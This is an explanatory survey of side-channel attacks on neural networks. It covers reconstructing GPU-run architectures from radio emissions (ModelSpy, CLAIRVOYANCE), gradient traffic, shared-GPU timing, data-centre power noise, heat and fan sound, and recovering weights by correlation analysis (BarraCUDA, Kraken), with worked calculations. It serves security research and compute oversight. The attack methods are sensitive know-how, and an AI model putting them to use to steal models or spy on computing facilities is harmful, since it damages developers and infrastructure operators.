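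A plaster wall 15 centimetres thick weakened the signal by at most 1.32 decibels, a 14% loss of amplitude. A concrete wall of similar thickness weakened it by up to 8.64 decibels, leaving 37% of the amplitude, which is equivalent to moving 2.7 times as far away in the far field.

Fixing a GPU's memory speed doesn't protect it. When Zhan and colleagues did this on Nvidia cards, their original attack stopped working, but a different signal appeared, and its strength followed the amount of data moving in and out of memory. Using this signal on one card, they identified web pages with 89.1% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for the original attack.

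In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, a follow-up from the same year, Liang, Zhan and colleagues applied the memory-traffic signal to neural networks. They had noticed that an Nvidia card stays at one high memory speed while running a network. They recorded a single RTX 2080 during inference from two metres away, both in the open and through 16 centimetres of drywall.

The researchers identified the layers of two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, by eye. In the signal, convolutions had an arched outline and ended with a gap. Pooling layers were too brief to see, but the researchers could infer one when a convolution took about half as long as the previous one. They call the work preliminary and give no overall accuracy.

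The researchers estimated the size of each layer from how long it took to run. On one type of input, a layer with 64 kernels of 3 × 3 weights took nearly twice as long as a layer with 32, so an attacker could tell them apart from a single recording. With 5 × 5 kernels and a stride of 2, however, the layer with 32 kernels was only about 2% quicker than the layer with 64. Each duration also varied by about 1% between recordings, so an attacker would need to combine several recordings to distinguish these two layers.

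An attacker can't calculate these durations from the amount of arithmetic alone. On a smaller image, a layer with 64 kernels of 3 × 3 took more than twice as long with a stride of 2 as with a stride of 1, even though the larger stride requires a quarter of the arithmetic. The GPU's software had probably switched to a different algorithm. The surest way to learn how long a layer takes is to run it on the same hardware and software.

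### Recognising a known network or rebuilding an unknown one

An attacker who suspects the victim is using a published design has an easier task. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, assumed the victim was running one of 15 well-known image networks. During inference, they held a probe above the chip of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for use outside data centres. Networks from the same family produced similar patterns, but larger members took longer, so running time distinguished them.

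One recording was enough for an identification, but Horváth and colleagues had two advantages that a spy would lack. They used the same device for profiling and for the attack, and the board signalled the start of each inference to their equipment.

*Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, a 2024 announcement from North Carolina State University, describes a way to reconstruct a network that isn't on any list of known networks. The target was Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs trained models in consumer and industrial devices, not one of the much larger TPUs on which Google trains its models.

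The researchers placed a probe on top of the chip and compared the signal from the network's first layer with 5,000 stored examples. The best match determined which 5,000 examples they used for the second layer, and they continued layer by layer to the end of the network. This takes 250,000 comparisons for a network with 50 layers. Comparing complete networks, with 5,000 options for each layer, would have required 5,000⁵⁰ comparisons.

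NC State reports an accuracy of 99.91% but does not define the measure in its announcement. If it is the share of layers recovered correctly, and if errors are independent, the attack would recover every layer of a 50-layer network about 96% of the time and of a 242-layer network about 80% of the time. Errors may not be independent, because a wrong match at one layer gives the attacker the wrong examples for matching the next. The attacker also needs an identical device for profiling and access to the victim's chip while it is running.

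### ModelSpy

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues combined reception from a distance with automatic reconstruction. They presented the attack, called ModelSpy, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. In their scenario, an attacker posing as a maintenance worker walks along the corridor outside an AI company's office with a receiver in a backpack. The attacker needs no access to the computer and does not have to know the input size or batch size. They tested the attack on five Nvidia consumer cards from the RTX 30 and 40 series, one at a time and only during inference.

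The number of possible networks makes any such attack difficult. With only five types of layer, a 100-layer network has about 10⁷⁰ possible sequences. The same type of layer can also produce different signals. In one 12-layer network the researchers examined, the GPU used one algorithm for the convolutions in layers 5 to 8 and another for the rest, and the two looked different in the recording. A program needs many labelled examples to recognise layers despite this variation, but radio recordings are laborious to label because the receiver and the GPU are not synchronised.

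Xiao and colleagues avoided most of this labelling by using memory traces. On a computer the attacker controls, Nvidia's profiling software records how much data the GPU reads and writes at each moment and which operation caused it. Memory traffic changes the strength of the radio signal, so a memory trace and a cleaned radio recording rise and fall together, although they differ in detail. A script can collect memory traces without radio equipment.

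The researchers trained their program on memory traces from 2,300 architectures, with noise added to make them look more like radio signals. They then trained it on radio recordings of another 260 architectures. When they skipped the memory traces, the share of each recording with the correct layer label fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, and the accuracy of the estimated hyperparameters fell from 94.2% to 86.2%.

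The program has three stages. The first is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It compares different parts of the recording so that clear stretches can help interpret noisy ones. The second stage assigns a layer type to each moment. The third uses 11 small networks, each estimating one kind of setting, such as kernel width, repeatedly throughout the layer. The program then takes the most common estimate for each setting. The stages do not include Maia and colleagues' final check, so the estimated layers may not fit together.

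Xiao and colleagues tested the program on 260 architectures that were not in its training data. Across the five cards, it correctly labelled 97.6% of the recording and correctly estimated 94.0% of the hyperparameters. The receiver was one metre away in these tests, although the results are often quoted next to the attack's six-metre range. When Xiao's group trained Maia and colleagues' program on the same radio recordings, it labelled 87.1% correctly.

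ModelSpy's layer labels look less accurate when measured by edit distance, the number of corrections needed per layer. The average was 0.14, compared with 0.49 for Maia and colleagues' program. For variants of ResNet-101, a deep image network, it was 0.20, or one correction for every five layers. ModelSpy can label nearly all of a recording correctly and still miss many layers, because short layers take up so little of it.

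Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy on new networks, but generated them in the same way as the training networks, by altering standard designs or combining common layers at random. They acknowledge that ModelSpy has difficulty with layer types or settings absent from its training data, such as kernels with an even width.

Even an imperfect copy of the architecture can be useful to an attacker. Xiao and colleagues trained copies of five image networks and used these copies to design small changes to images that would make the original networks misclassify them. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about 54% of the time on average, compared with 31% using a mixture of standard architectures. An attacker would still need suitable data to train the copies, because ModelSpy does not recover the weights.

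### Distance, walls and unfamiliar hardware

Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy under harder conditions on one card, an RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 networks that were not in the training data. Without a wall or extra interference, it estimated 88.4% of the hyperparameters correctly, somewhat below its average across the five cards.

| Condition | Recording with correct layer label | Correct hyperparameters |
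| --- | --- | --- |
| No wall or added interference | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Receiver five metres away | Above 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Wi-Fi router two metres from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |

The figures for walls come from the researchers' chart. Their text makes the weaker claim that layer accuracy stayed above 90.1% behind every wall.

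ModelSpy's accuracy drops quickly near the limit of its range. At seven metres it labelled only 42.3% of the recording correctly, although in the far field the signal weakens by only about 3 decibels between five and seven metres. Xiao and colleagues tested walls and distance separately, so they did not measure the combined effect. If a concrete wall removed 8.64 decibels, as in the worst case that Zhan and colleagues measured, a receiver five metres away would pick up as much signal as one at 13.5 metres in the open. ModelSpy would probably fail there with the same antenna. A larger antenna can compensate for some of the loss, and in a preliminary experiment the researchers received a usable signal from more than 10 metres, but they did not report the reconstruction's accuracy.

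Accuracy also depends on which card the attacker trains on. When Xiao and colleagues trained on one card and attacked another, average layer accuracy was 91.6% between different RTX 30 cards, 85.5% between the two RTX 40 cards and 70.5% between the generations. (Their text swaps the first two averages, but the individual results support the order given here.) All five are consumer cards from the same company, with similar memory. A data-centre GPU such as the H100 differs from them much more than they differ from each other, so an attacker targeting one would almost certainly need to profile one first.

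Software matters almost as much. A program trained on networks in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, labelled only 66.9% of the recording correctly when the victim used TensorFlow, another library. Training on both libraries raised this to 95.0%. An attacker can therefore prepare for several libraries the victim might use, but only if those libraries are available for profiling.

### Large transformers

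ModelSpy's test networks included some transformers. For variants of BERT, an early language model, the average edit distance was 0.093. Xiao and colleagues also recorded signals from models they label Llama and ChatGPT. They did not report reconstructing either model, though some of the structure is visible in the signals. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, so the recording with that label presumably came from a smaller, related model.

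A large transformer is in one respect an easier target than an image network such as ResNet-101, whose layers vary in size. Most large transformers repeat the same layer dozens of times at the same width, so an observer only needs to count the layers and measure one, and each repetition is another chance to measure it. Averaging the width estimates for 80 identical layers, each with an independent error of 10%, would reduce the error to about 1%, but it would not remove an error common to all the estimates, such as one caused by profiling the wrong GPU.

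Counting repeated layers might help an observer separate a model's size from its batch size. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × L × d² parameters, where L is the number of layers and d is their width. In the earlier example with 64 GPUs, a step time of 8.2 seconds fitted both a 70-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter model with twice the batch size. If the observer counts 80 layers, the larger model would have a width of about 8,500 and the smaller one about 6,000.

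Each layer takes about 34 milliseconds in the forward pass of either model, but the share of that time spent comparing tokens with each other differs. For sequences of s tokens, this comparison takes about s/(12d) times as much arithmetic as the rest of the layer. At 4,096 tokens, the ratio is 4.0% for the larger model and 5.7% for the smaller, or about 1.3 and 1.8 milliseconds per layer. A probe on a GPU's supply cable could in principle detect the difference, but only if the observer knew the sequence length and had profiled the same software, because GPUs run the two kinds of calculation at different efficiencies.

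The experiments above did not test training. Maia and colleagues suggest that an attacker could isolate the forward passes of a training run and apply their method to each one, which would give the attacker many recordings of the same network instead of one. The backward pass could provide a cross-check. But the attacker would first have to separate the forward and backward passes from each other and from the exchange of gradients.

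A GPU can fuse several operations into one to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. This makes the layers harder to separate because it removes the pauses between operations and some of the memory traffic that ModelSpy relies on. When Xiao and colleagues tested fused operations, they added combined labels such as "convolution plus activation" and lost little accuracy. That works if the attacker can run the same fused operations during profiling, but a developer that writes its own may not make them available.

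In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many smaller networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts and each token uses 8, the GPU does only an eighth of the arithmetic needed to run them all. An observer who judged size by duration alone could seriously underestimate the model. The observer might correct the estimate using memory traffic, because in a large batch nearly every expert receives some tokens and the GPU must read all their weights. The router's choices also change from batch to batch, so the layers would no longer have identical durations, and averaging over steps would blur them.

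Large models also run on many chips at once. If a developer divides every matrix among eight GPUs, a probe on one of them picks up only an eighth of each layer's work. If the developer gives each GPU a different group of layers, the probe picks up only part of the sequence. Maia and colleagues' sensor could separate neighbouring cards because it was almost touching the cable. From across a room, the signals arrive mixed together. Xiao and colleagues propose using several antennas to separate them but leave this to future work. Zhan and colleagues found that two similar cards can have slightly different clock frequencies, which might help distinguish them. With thousands of GPUs in a hall, however, many of those frequencies would probably overlap. Interference from other devices is also a problem, since a single Wi-Fi router one metre from the victim noticeably reduced ModelSpy's accuracy.

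A standard architecture is also worth less to a thief. Fine-tuning an open model usually leaves its published layers unchanged, so an observer only needs to recognise the model, as Horváth and colleagues did with their 15 networks. A secret architecture is most valuable where it departs from published designs, for instance in a new kind of layer. An attacker is least able to profile those parts, so the methods tested so far would probably recover them least accurately.

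## Observing training through networks, shared hardware and buildings

An attacker who can't get a sensor near a GPU may still be able to observe a model while it trains. The machines in a training job send each other gradients at every step, a rented GPU may also be running a stranger's program, and a large cluster's power draw varies with its workload for weeks. Researchers have attacked small training jobs through network traffic and shared GPUs. Others have estimated servers' power draw from electrical noise, heat and sound, but did not report testing AI workloads. There is no publicly documented case of anyone intercepting a large training run through its emanations, power supply or network traffic.

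### Gradient traffic and layer sizes

Training software often divides each batch among several machines, called workers. In one common arrangement, each worker sends its gradients to a parameter server, a machine that combines them, updates the weights and sends the new values back. Every weight has one gradient, so the number of bytes a worker sends in each step is proportional to the number of weights. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but hardly changes the number of bytes.

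The timing of the traffic can also show where one layer ends and another begins. The worker sends each layer's gradients while the backward pass continues, so the traffic comes in one burst per layer, starting with the last layer.

A burst usually contains gradients for biases as well as weights. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its sums, and a convolutional layer has one for each kernel. An eavesdropper who can tell the biases from the weights can work out the kernel width, because

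weights = kernels in previous layer × kernels in this layer × (kernel width)²

Suppose the previous layer has 64 kernels, and the eavesdropper counts 768 bytes of biases and 1,228,800 bytes of weights in the network traffic. At four bytes per number, the layer has 192 biases and 307,200 weights. It has one kernel per bias, so it has 192 kernels. Dividing 307,200 by 64 × 192 gives 25, so each kernel is 5 pixels wide. This arithmetic works whatever hardware the victim uses, whereas an attacker who uses radio signals has to infer such sizes from how long a layer takes on a particular GPU.

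### An attack on three desktop computers

In *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, Dai, Guo and Wang used this traffic to reconstruct neural networks during training. They trained 20 networks, mostly older image classifier designs, on three Dell desktop computers, with two as workers and the third as the parameter server. Training ran on the computers' CPUs, without GPUs.

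The attacker in this scenario can observe the volume and timing of a worker's traffic and has also rented space on the same physical computer. The attacker reads the energy counters that Intel builds into its processors, which report energy use separately for the processor cores and the memory. Because the computer's own software supplies these readings, the attack needs no antenna and exploits side channels but not emanations.

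A worker sends nothing during most of the forward pass, so regular gaps in its traffic show roughly when that pass happens. In seven of the networks, a full step took between 0.08 and 32 seconds. Power readings give finer detail because memory power peaks when the processor loads the next layer. In one test, these peaks marked the boundaries between layers to within 2.45 milliseconds on average, about 1.5% of a layer's duration.

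Convolutional layers were easy to distinguish from fully connected ones, in which every input feeds every output. Among layers with the same number of weights, the convolutional ones took 200 to 600 times as long, because they use each weight at many positions in the image. On networks absent from its training data, the attack's best classifier labelled 99.8% of the pieces correctly. That figure slightly overstates its skill, since about 97% of the pieces were convolutional and labelling every piece convolutional would have been about 97% accurate. However, the classifier also correctly identified about 97% of the fully connected pieces.

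The size estimates were more accurate for larger blocks of parameters. The average error was about 70% for blocks of up to 500 bytes, 1.5% for blocks between 500 bytes and 50 megabytes, and practically zero above that. To correct small errors, the attack rounded its estimates to multiples of 64, which designers often choose. In a ten-layer network, this rounding produced two wrong widths, 1,984 instead of 2,000 and 1,024 instead of 1,000. The attack recovered the other eight widths exactly, along with nine of the ten activation functions.

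For AlexNet, the attack found the right number of kernels in all five convolutional layers but the wrong kernel width in two. For one of the two, the layer in the worked example above, it gave a width of 3 instead of 5. Dai and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of more than 90% for hyperparameters. They did not try to recover weights, and they could not detect pooling layers, so they filled these in based on how people usually design such networks.

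The attack also tolerated some interference. When the researchers ran a busy database on the same worker, the attack still located the forward pass to within 4 milliseconds. Errors in locating the boundary of the last layer reached 23%, because that layer took only about 2 milliseconds.

The published attack doesn't cover large language models, because it works only on networks whose layers form a simple chain, and transformers contain connections that bypass layers. An eavesdropper also has to be listening from the start of a run to capture the clearest traffic. MXNet, the training library used in the experiments, which its developers have since retired, reliably sends layers one at a time only in about the first two steps. After that, it may combine layers before sending them. A restart after a failure might provide another chance.

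### Counting bytes in a large run

Even without separating the layers, an eavesdropper could learn the size of a large model from the total traffic. Large clusters usually do without a parameter server. The machines pass partial sums to each other until every one has the combined result. If K machines each hold a copy of a model with N parameters, and each gradient takes b bytes, an efficient exchange requires every machine to send about

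V = 2 × (K − 1)/K × N × b

bytes per step. Take the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, with a step time of 8.2 seconds. If the GPUs sit in eight servers, each server holds a copy of the weights and each gradient takes two bytes, every server sends about 245 gigabytes per step. A 35-billion-parameter model with twice the batch size has the same step time but sends only about 123 gigabytes. The rhythm on the power line can't distinguish these two runs, whereas a byte count can. Overlapping the exchange with calculation may shrink the dip in power, but the bytes still cross the cable.

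The observer has to guess some of the details. Gradients of four bytes instead of two would double the traffic. Some developers save memory by splitting the weights among the machines. The machines then send each other weights as well as gradients, which typically increases traffic by about half. With LoRA, only the small added matrices have gradients. If these contain 200 million parameters, each server sends about 0.7 gigabytes per step, which reveals the size of the added matrices but not of the model.

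Getting access to the traffic is harder than doing the calculations. The traffic normally stays on cables inside the hall, so an eavesdropper would need control of a switch, a tap on a cable or a position on the same cloud network. Dai and colleagues cite research in which a cloud customer without special privileges inferred the shape of another customer's traffic by competing with it for the same link. When one job spans several campuses, some of the traffic has to travel between them on long-distance fibre. A state that can tap that fibre could measure the traffic's volume and timing without entering any of the campuses.

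### Timing attacks on a shared GPU

Training on a single GPU sends no gradients over a network, but another program on the same GPU can measure the training job's activity, as the Leaky DNN attack showed in 2020. Such attacks rely on timing rather than emanations, so a metal enclosure around the server does not stop them.

*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) exploits the way Nvidia GPUs switch between programs. By default, each program has the GPU to itself for a short period called a time slice. The attacker runs a program that does almost nothing but lasts long enough for the GPU to interrupt it. Any extra time the program takes to finish is the length of the victim's turn. By repeating this, the attacker records how long the victim's turns last, which depends on the neural network being trained.

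Kim and colleagues tested 20 well-known networks while they trained on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, using cards from three Nvidia generations. Their classifier identified the network with an average F1 score of 94.4%. The F1 score combines missed and false identifications, and random guessing would score about 5%. The classifier scored 94.8% with one set of training images and 94.0% with another. The timing evidently depends much more on the network than on the images, so the attack reveals little or nothing about the training data.

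The score fell to 85.9% when a fixed number of other programs shared the GPU, and to 50.2% in the worst case when that number varied. Kim and colleagues present the work as evidence that GPU scheduling leaks information, and don't claim that their attack is more powerful than earlier ones. The attack recognises networks from a known list and can't rebuild an unfamiliar one. DeepPeep, an earlier attack that also needs signals from training, is less precise. According to *EZClone* (2023), it can identify a network's family but can't use GPU activity alone to tell members of that family apart.

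Renting a whole GPU does not necessarily protect a customer either. Researchers have shown that a program on one GPU can be used to spy on a program on another GPU in the same machine through the chips' caches, which are small stores of recently used data. A developer can remove this risk by not sharing the machine, which is much cheaper than shielding a building.

### Electrical noise, heat and sound

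An observer with no access to the victim's machines may still share a building with them. In a colocation data centre, several tenants install their own servers in one hall and share its power and cooling.

The most detailed building-level experiment measured electrical noise. To keep the current it draws smooth, a server's power supply uses a circuit that switches tens of thousands of times a second, which leaves a ripple on the shared power line. Small differences between components give each supply its own switching frequency, even within the same production batch, so one voltage sensor can monitor many servers at once and tell them apart. The ripple also changes with the server's power, in frequency on some server models and in strength on others.

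Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues measured six Dell and four Lenovo servers in this way for five days in *Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI* (2023). They estimated each server's power once a second, with an average error below about 7%. The servers ran ordinary processor workloads that followed records of web traffic and similar demand, not AI training or inference. The researchers propose the method as a cheap power meter for data-centre operators, but a tenant on the same circuit could use it to monitor a neighbour.

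A sensor that takes one reading a second could follow an 8.2-second training step, but not a one-second step. But the hardware may be slower than the sensor. When the researchers suddenly raised the servers' power, the estimate for a Lenovo server followed immediately, while the estimate for a Dell server took nearly half an hour to reach the new level. Individual training steps would not be visible in the Dell estimate.

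The ripple doesn't travel far, because the transformers that feed each group of racks block it. A sensor has to be on the same side of the transformer as the target, and on the same phase of the supply. Sen Gupta and colleagues calculate that one phase of a typical unit could feed 200 servers of 250 watts. An eight-GPU training server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the same phase would feed only about five of them. Having fewer servers on a phase makes them easier to tell apart, but the method fails if the building distributes direct current or if several servers share a power supply, as they do in many of the newest AI racks.

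Heat gives a much coarser picture. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) considers a hostile tenant who wants to cause a power cut by suddenly increasing their own load and overloading the shared supply. To time this, the attacker needs to know when the neighbours are drawing the most power. The researchers simulated airflow in a 200-kilowatt data centre and placed six temperature sensors on the attacker's racks. Hot air from the neighbours' servers took up to 100 seconds to reach the sensors.

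The simulated attacker took a reading every 10 seconds and estimated the neighbours' total power with an average error of 3%. This low average was easier to achieve because the neighbours' power had a large constant part. When the researchers added an artificial jump in power, the estimate took up to 15 minutes to catch up. The attacker also had to model how air moved through the hall. Attacking whenever the temperature rose above a fixed threshold caught only 3.9% of the opportunities to overload the supply, compared with 54% for the full method.

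Cooling fans react faster than drifting air. Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018) found in *Why Some Like It Loud* that the energy of a Dell server's fan noise grew with roughly the 6.8th power of its electricity use, so a 10% increase in electricity use almost doubles the noise energy. But fans respond to temperature, not directly to power, and the noise lagged by about 60 seconds after the largest change they tested.

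The team tried the method in a university data centre, with one rack of real servers and two loudspeakers standing in for other tenants. The air conditioning was louder than the servers, but most of its noise was at lower frequencies, so the researchers could filter it out. In a year-long simulation based on the recordings, the attacker caught 54% of the opportunities to overload the supply, and a little more than half of the attacks came at the wrong time. The microphones had a useful range of several metres, perhaps ten or slightly more.

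Neither the study of heat nor the study of fan noise identifies any AI workload. Both used power records from Facebook and Baidu computing clusters and from logs of batch jobs. A microphone or thermometer with a delay of a minute or more could not follow training steps that last seconds, but it might detect that a run had started or had stopped for half an hour. Many large AI clusters now cool their chips with water, which leaves less heat in the air and less work for the fans. A sensor on the water pipes could measure the heat instead, but it would also respond slowly.

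### From power to total computation

Even a slow meter is enough for an estimate of how much computation went into a training run. If the facility draws power P, the number of chips is roughly P divided by an overhead factor o, for cooling and electrical losses, and by p, the power each chip uses including its share of the server and network. Multiplying by the effective speed R of each chip, the duration T and the fraction u of that time spent training gives

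C = P / (o × p) × R × T × u

Suppose an observer knows that a site drew 30 megawatts for 60 days and believes it was training one model on H100s. Under the central assumptions in the table below, the site has 20,000 GPUs and performs 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, or about 3.7 × 10²⁵ over 54 productive days. The ranges in the table are illustrative.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Plausible range | Effect on the estimate |
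| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facility power | 30 MW | 28.5 to 31.5 MW | −5% to +5% |
| Overhead factor | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 | +9% to −14% |
| Power per GPU, with its share of the equipment | 1.25 kW | 1.0 to 1.5 kW | +25% to −17% |
| Effective speed per GPU | 400 TFLOP/s | 300 to 500 TFLOP/s | −25% to +25% |
| Share of the time spent training | 90% | 80% to 97% | −11% to +8% |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 1.4, or 2.6 to 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If all the errors are in the same direction, the range widens to 1.7 to 7.2 × 10²⁵. Even the lowest figure exceeds 10²⁵, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

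Mistakes about what the site is doing could matter more than anything in the table. The true figure would be half the estimate if half of the chips were answering customers' queries, and twice the estimate if the site used newer chips that do twice as much work for the same energy. The formula would also overestimate the total for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many of its own training examples. Generating them is inference, during which chips can draw a lot of power while doing much less arithmetic.

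The total number of operations also doesn't determine the model's size. At six operations per parameter per token, 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations would train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 15.5 trillion tokens, or a 200-billion-parameter model on 31 trillion.

Besides scale, the power record shows when the run started and finished and how often it stopped. After a serious failure, thousands of chips wait while the software reloads the last checkpoint, which causes a large drop in power that lasts for minutes. An observer who counts these stops learns how reliable the cluster is. A final stop followed by a steady inference load might suggest that the developer has finished the model and put it to use.

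The power record contains almost no information about what the model has learned. The same network would draw nearly the same power whether it trained on chemistry papers or novels, if the text came in blocks of the same length. A better training algorithm that reached the same result in half the steps would look like a shorter run. The record is also too small to reveal the weights. Ten readings a second for 60 days amount to about 52 million numbers, most of which repeat the same cycle, while a 70-billion-parameter model has more than a thousand times as many weights.

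### Whether thousands of chips drown each other out

A training run's slow, shared rhythm on the power line grows with the size of the run, so running many chips at once does not hide it. But faster signals blur, because the chips are never exactly in step.

Suppose that 10,000 chips run the same pattern and that their timing varies with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. A component that repeats once a second remains almost intact in the total signal. At 100 cycles a second, only about 0.7% of each chip's contribution still adds in step, giving a shared signal 72 times that of one chip. The rest adds at random to about 100 times the signal of one chip, so the shared pattern is weaker than the random part. At 1,000 cycles a second, essentially none of the shared pattern remains. Many developers also divide the layers among groups of chips, so some chips run early layers while others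 run late ones. The signals from different layers then overlap in the total even if the timing is perfect.

Radio signals from different chips combine into a jumble, because the chips' clocks aren't locked together and, at gigahertz frequencies, a difference of a few centimetres in distance noticeably shifts one signal against another. A distant receiver therefore can't follow any single chip. But if every chip's signal strengthens and weakens with the training step, the total power does too. A receiver outside the hall might detect this rhythm even though it couldn't recover a single layer. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a training cluster.

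The protection also mostly disappears at close range, so running many chips together hinders an eavesdropper in the car park but does little against a technician who hides a probe inside a server. At low radio frequencies, where both distances lie within the near field, a chip 10 centimetres from the probe produces a thousand times the field there that an identical chip a metre away does. Even 64 chips at one metre, perfectly in step, would together produce only about 6% of the field of the nearby chip.

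The electrical-noise experiment shows that signals on a shared line can remain separate if their frequencies differ. The six Dell servers had switching frequencies spread over 565 Hz, and each server moved within a band about 80 Hz wide as its power changed, so seven such servers would fill the range. Sen Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that overlaps become more likely as the number of servers grows. They suggest estimating the power of servers whose signals overlap from that of other servers running the same application, since the power of such servers tends to vary together. In a synchronised training run, an eavesdropper could learn the rhythm of the whole job from one server with a clear signal.

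Sound raises a similar problem because the noise energy of separate racks adds up at the microphone and the nearest rack dominates. The fan-noise study used a statistical method that splits the recording into groups of racks whose noise rises and falls together. All the racks in a training run would probably be in the same group, unless some were too far away for the microphone to pick up.

Unrelated jobs mask activity better than other chips in the same run do. Two large jobs with different step times produce separate peaks in the frequency spectrum, which an observer can distinguish. Hundreds of small jobs produce a broad band of fluctuations, and an observer can learn little about any one job from their total power. A cloud data centre with many customers is therefore harder to monitor through its power line than a campus that one developer has built for one run.

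Batteries and power smoothing can completely hide the rhythm of training steps from a meter outside the building. If power drops by 20 megawatts for half a second at the end of each step, a bank of batteries needs to absorb only 10 megajoules, or about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, and release it during the next step. Batteries can't easily hide a long stop, because an hour at 20 megawatts is 20 megawatt-hours, 7,200 times as much. Hiding the whole run would mean storing energy for weeks or drawing the same power all year, with the chips doing pointless work whenever no model was training. Smoothing can therefore hide the length of a training step while barely changing the observer's estimate of the run's total computation.

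## Whether weights or training data can be recovered

Researchers have recovered weights from the electromagnetic signals of GPUs, but the largest experiment described here recovered only a few thousand. All the models were running inference, so their weights stayed fixed. The researchers placed sensors beside the chip or, in one experiment, an antenna a metre away. Their statistical method needs many recordings of the same weight, which an attacker can't easily collect while a model is training.

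### Correlation analysis

The method comes from the attack on smart cards. An attacker guesses different values for a weight, predicts how strong the chip's signal would be for many known inputs if each value were right, and keeps the value whose predictions best fit the recordings.

A chip can't add up all of a layer's products of inputs x and weights w at once, so it keeps a running total, called a partial sum:

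sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

The chip usually writes the new total over the old one in a register, a tiny storage location inside the processor. The signal at that moment depends partly on how many bits flip between 0 and 1.

Suppose the old total is 5, which is 00101 in binary. If the weight is 2, an input of 3 changes the total to 11 (01011) and flips three bits, while an input of 1 changes it to 7 (00111) and flips one. If the weight is 4, either input flips two bits. If the signal is stronger for an input of 3 than for an input of 1, the attacker has evidence that the weight is 2 rather than 4.

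One comparison proves nothing, because thousands of other operations affect the signal at the same moment. The attacker therefore records many runs with different inputs and, for each guess, calculates the correlation between the predicted number of flips h and the measured signal t:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

Here h̄ and t̄ are averages over all the recordings. The attacker keeps the guess with the highest correlation, adds that weight's product to the total and moves on to the next weight.

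With more recordings, the attacker can use a weaker signal. An unrelated guess correlates with the signal by chance at about 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings, and the largest of 35,000 such correlations is about four times that. With 20 million recordings, the largest is about 0.0009, so the attacker can pick out a weight that accounts for only about a millionth of the variation in the signal.

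The attacker has to know the inputs, the network's architecture and the order in which the software adds up the products. The weight also has to stay the same in every recording.

### From small devices to GPUs

The early attacks were on small, slow chips. *SCA Strikes Back*, by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, describes recovering layers and weights from an edge device (one that runs AI outside a data centre) by feeding it known random inputs. *AI Attacks AI* (2025), by Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, explains that microcontrollers are easy targets because they carry out one operation at a time. It also lists an attack on an Intel AI accelerator that recovered only some of the weights.

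In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues reported what they believed was the first recovery of weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, running versions of the image network EfficientNet-B0. They removed the heatsinks and held a probe near components beside the chip. They also needed an identical device on which they could change the weights to see when each one affected the signal.

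On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters from the network's first two layers, about 0.2% of the 5.3 million in a standard EfficientNet-B0. Recording took ten days, aligning the recordings another day or two, and the analysis about six minutes per weight. At that rate, analyzing all 5.3 million would take one computer about 60 years, or a thousand computers about three weeks. Horvath and colleagues likewise concluded that they lacked the resources to extract the whole model but that a well-funded company or state would have them. Even if every weight were as easy to recover as these, a 70-billion-parameter model would take 100,000 such computers about eight years.

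The weights on the Orin Nano had 8 bits instead of 16, so each had only 256 possible values. Finding one weight took an average of 300,000 recordings. In most layers, however, the chip adds four products before storing the total, so an attacker has to guess four weights together, with 4.3 billion possible combinations. The researchers recovered 316 parameters, all from the first layer.

They suggest that an attacker could get past this obstacle by using only recordings in which three of the four inputs happen to be zero. Zeros are common inside a network because a popular activation function turns every negative number into zero. If each input were zero half the time, independently of the others, one recording in eight would have zeros in the three required places.

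The first layer is also the easiest target because the attacker can know its inputs directly. The attacker needs the first layer's weights to calculate the second layer's inputs, so errors in those weights carry forward. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes a software attack that recovered all of a first layer's weights, with an average error below 1%, from an SGX enclave, a region of memory that Intel processors protect even from the operating system. The attack used memory access patterns rather than emanations.

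### Kraken beside the chip and a metre away

*Kraken*, published in March 2026 by several of the same researchers, extended the method to Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that multiply small matrices. Large language models rely on them heavily. Tensor Cores do so many multiplications at once that any single one is hard to pick out. But a GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and threads in a group often apply the same weight to different inputs. The researchers improved their predictions by adding up the expected bit flips across the group. They also combined measurements from several moments in the same recording when the chip used the same weight.

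The near-field attack used a probe held above the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. The inputs were chosen so that only one in four was nonzero, which made it possible to find one weight at a time. When three moments were combined, the correct value for one of the weights ranked first after about 10,000 recordings.

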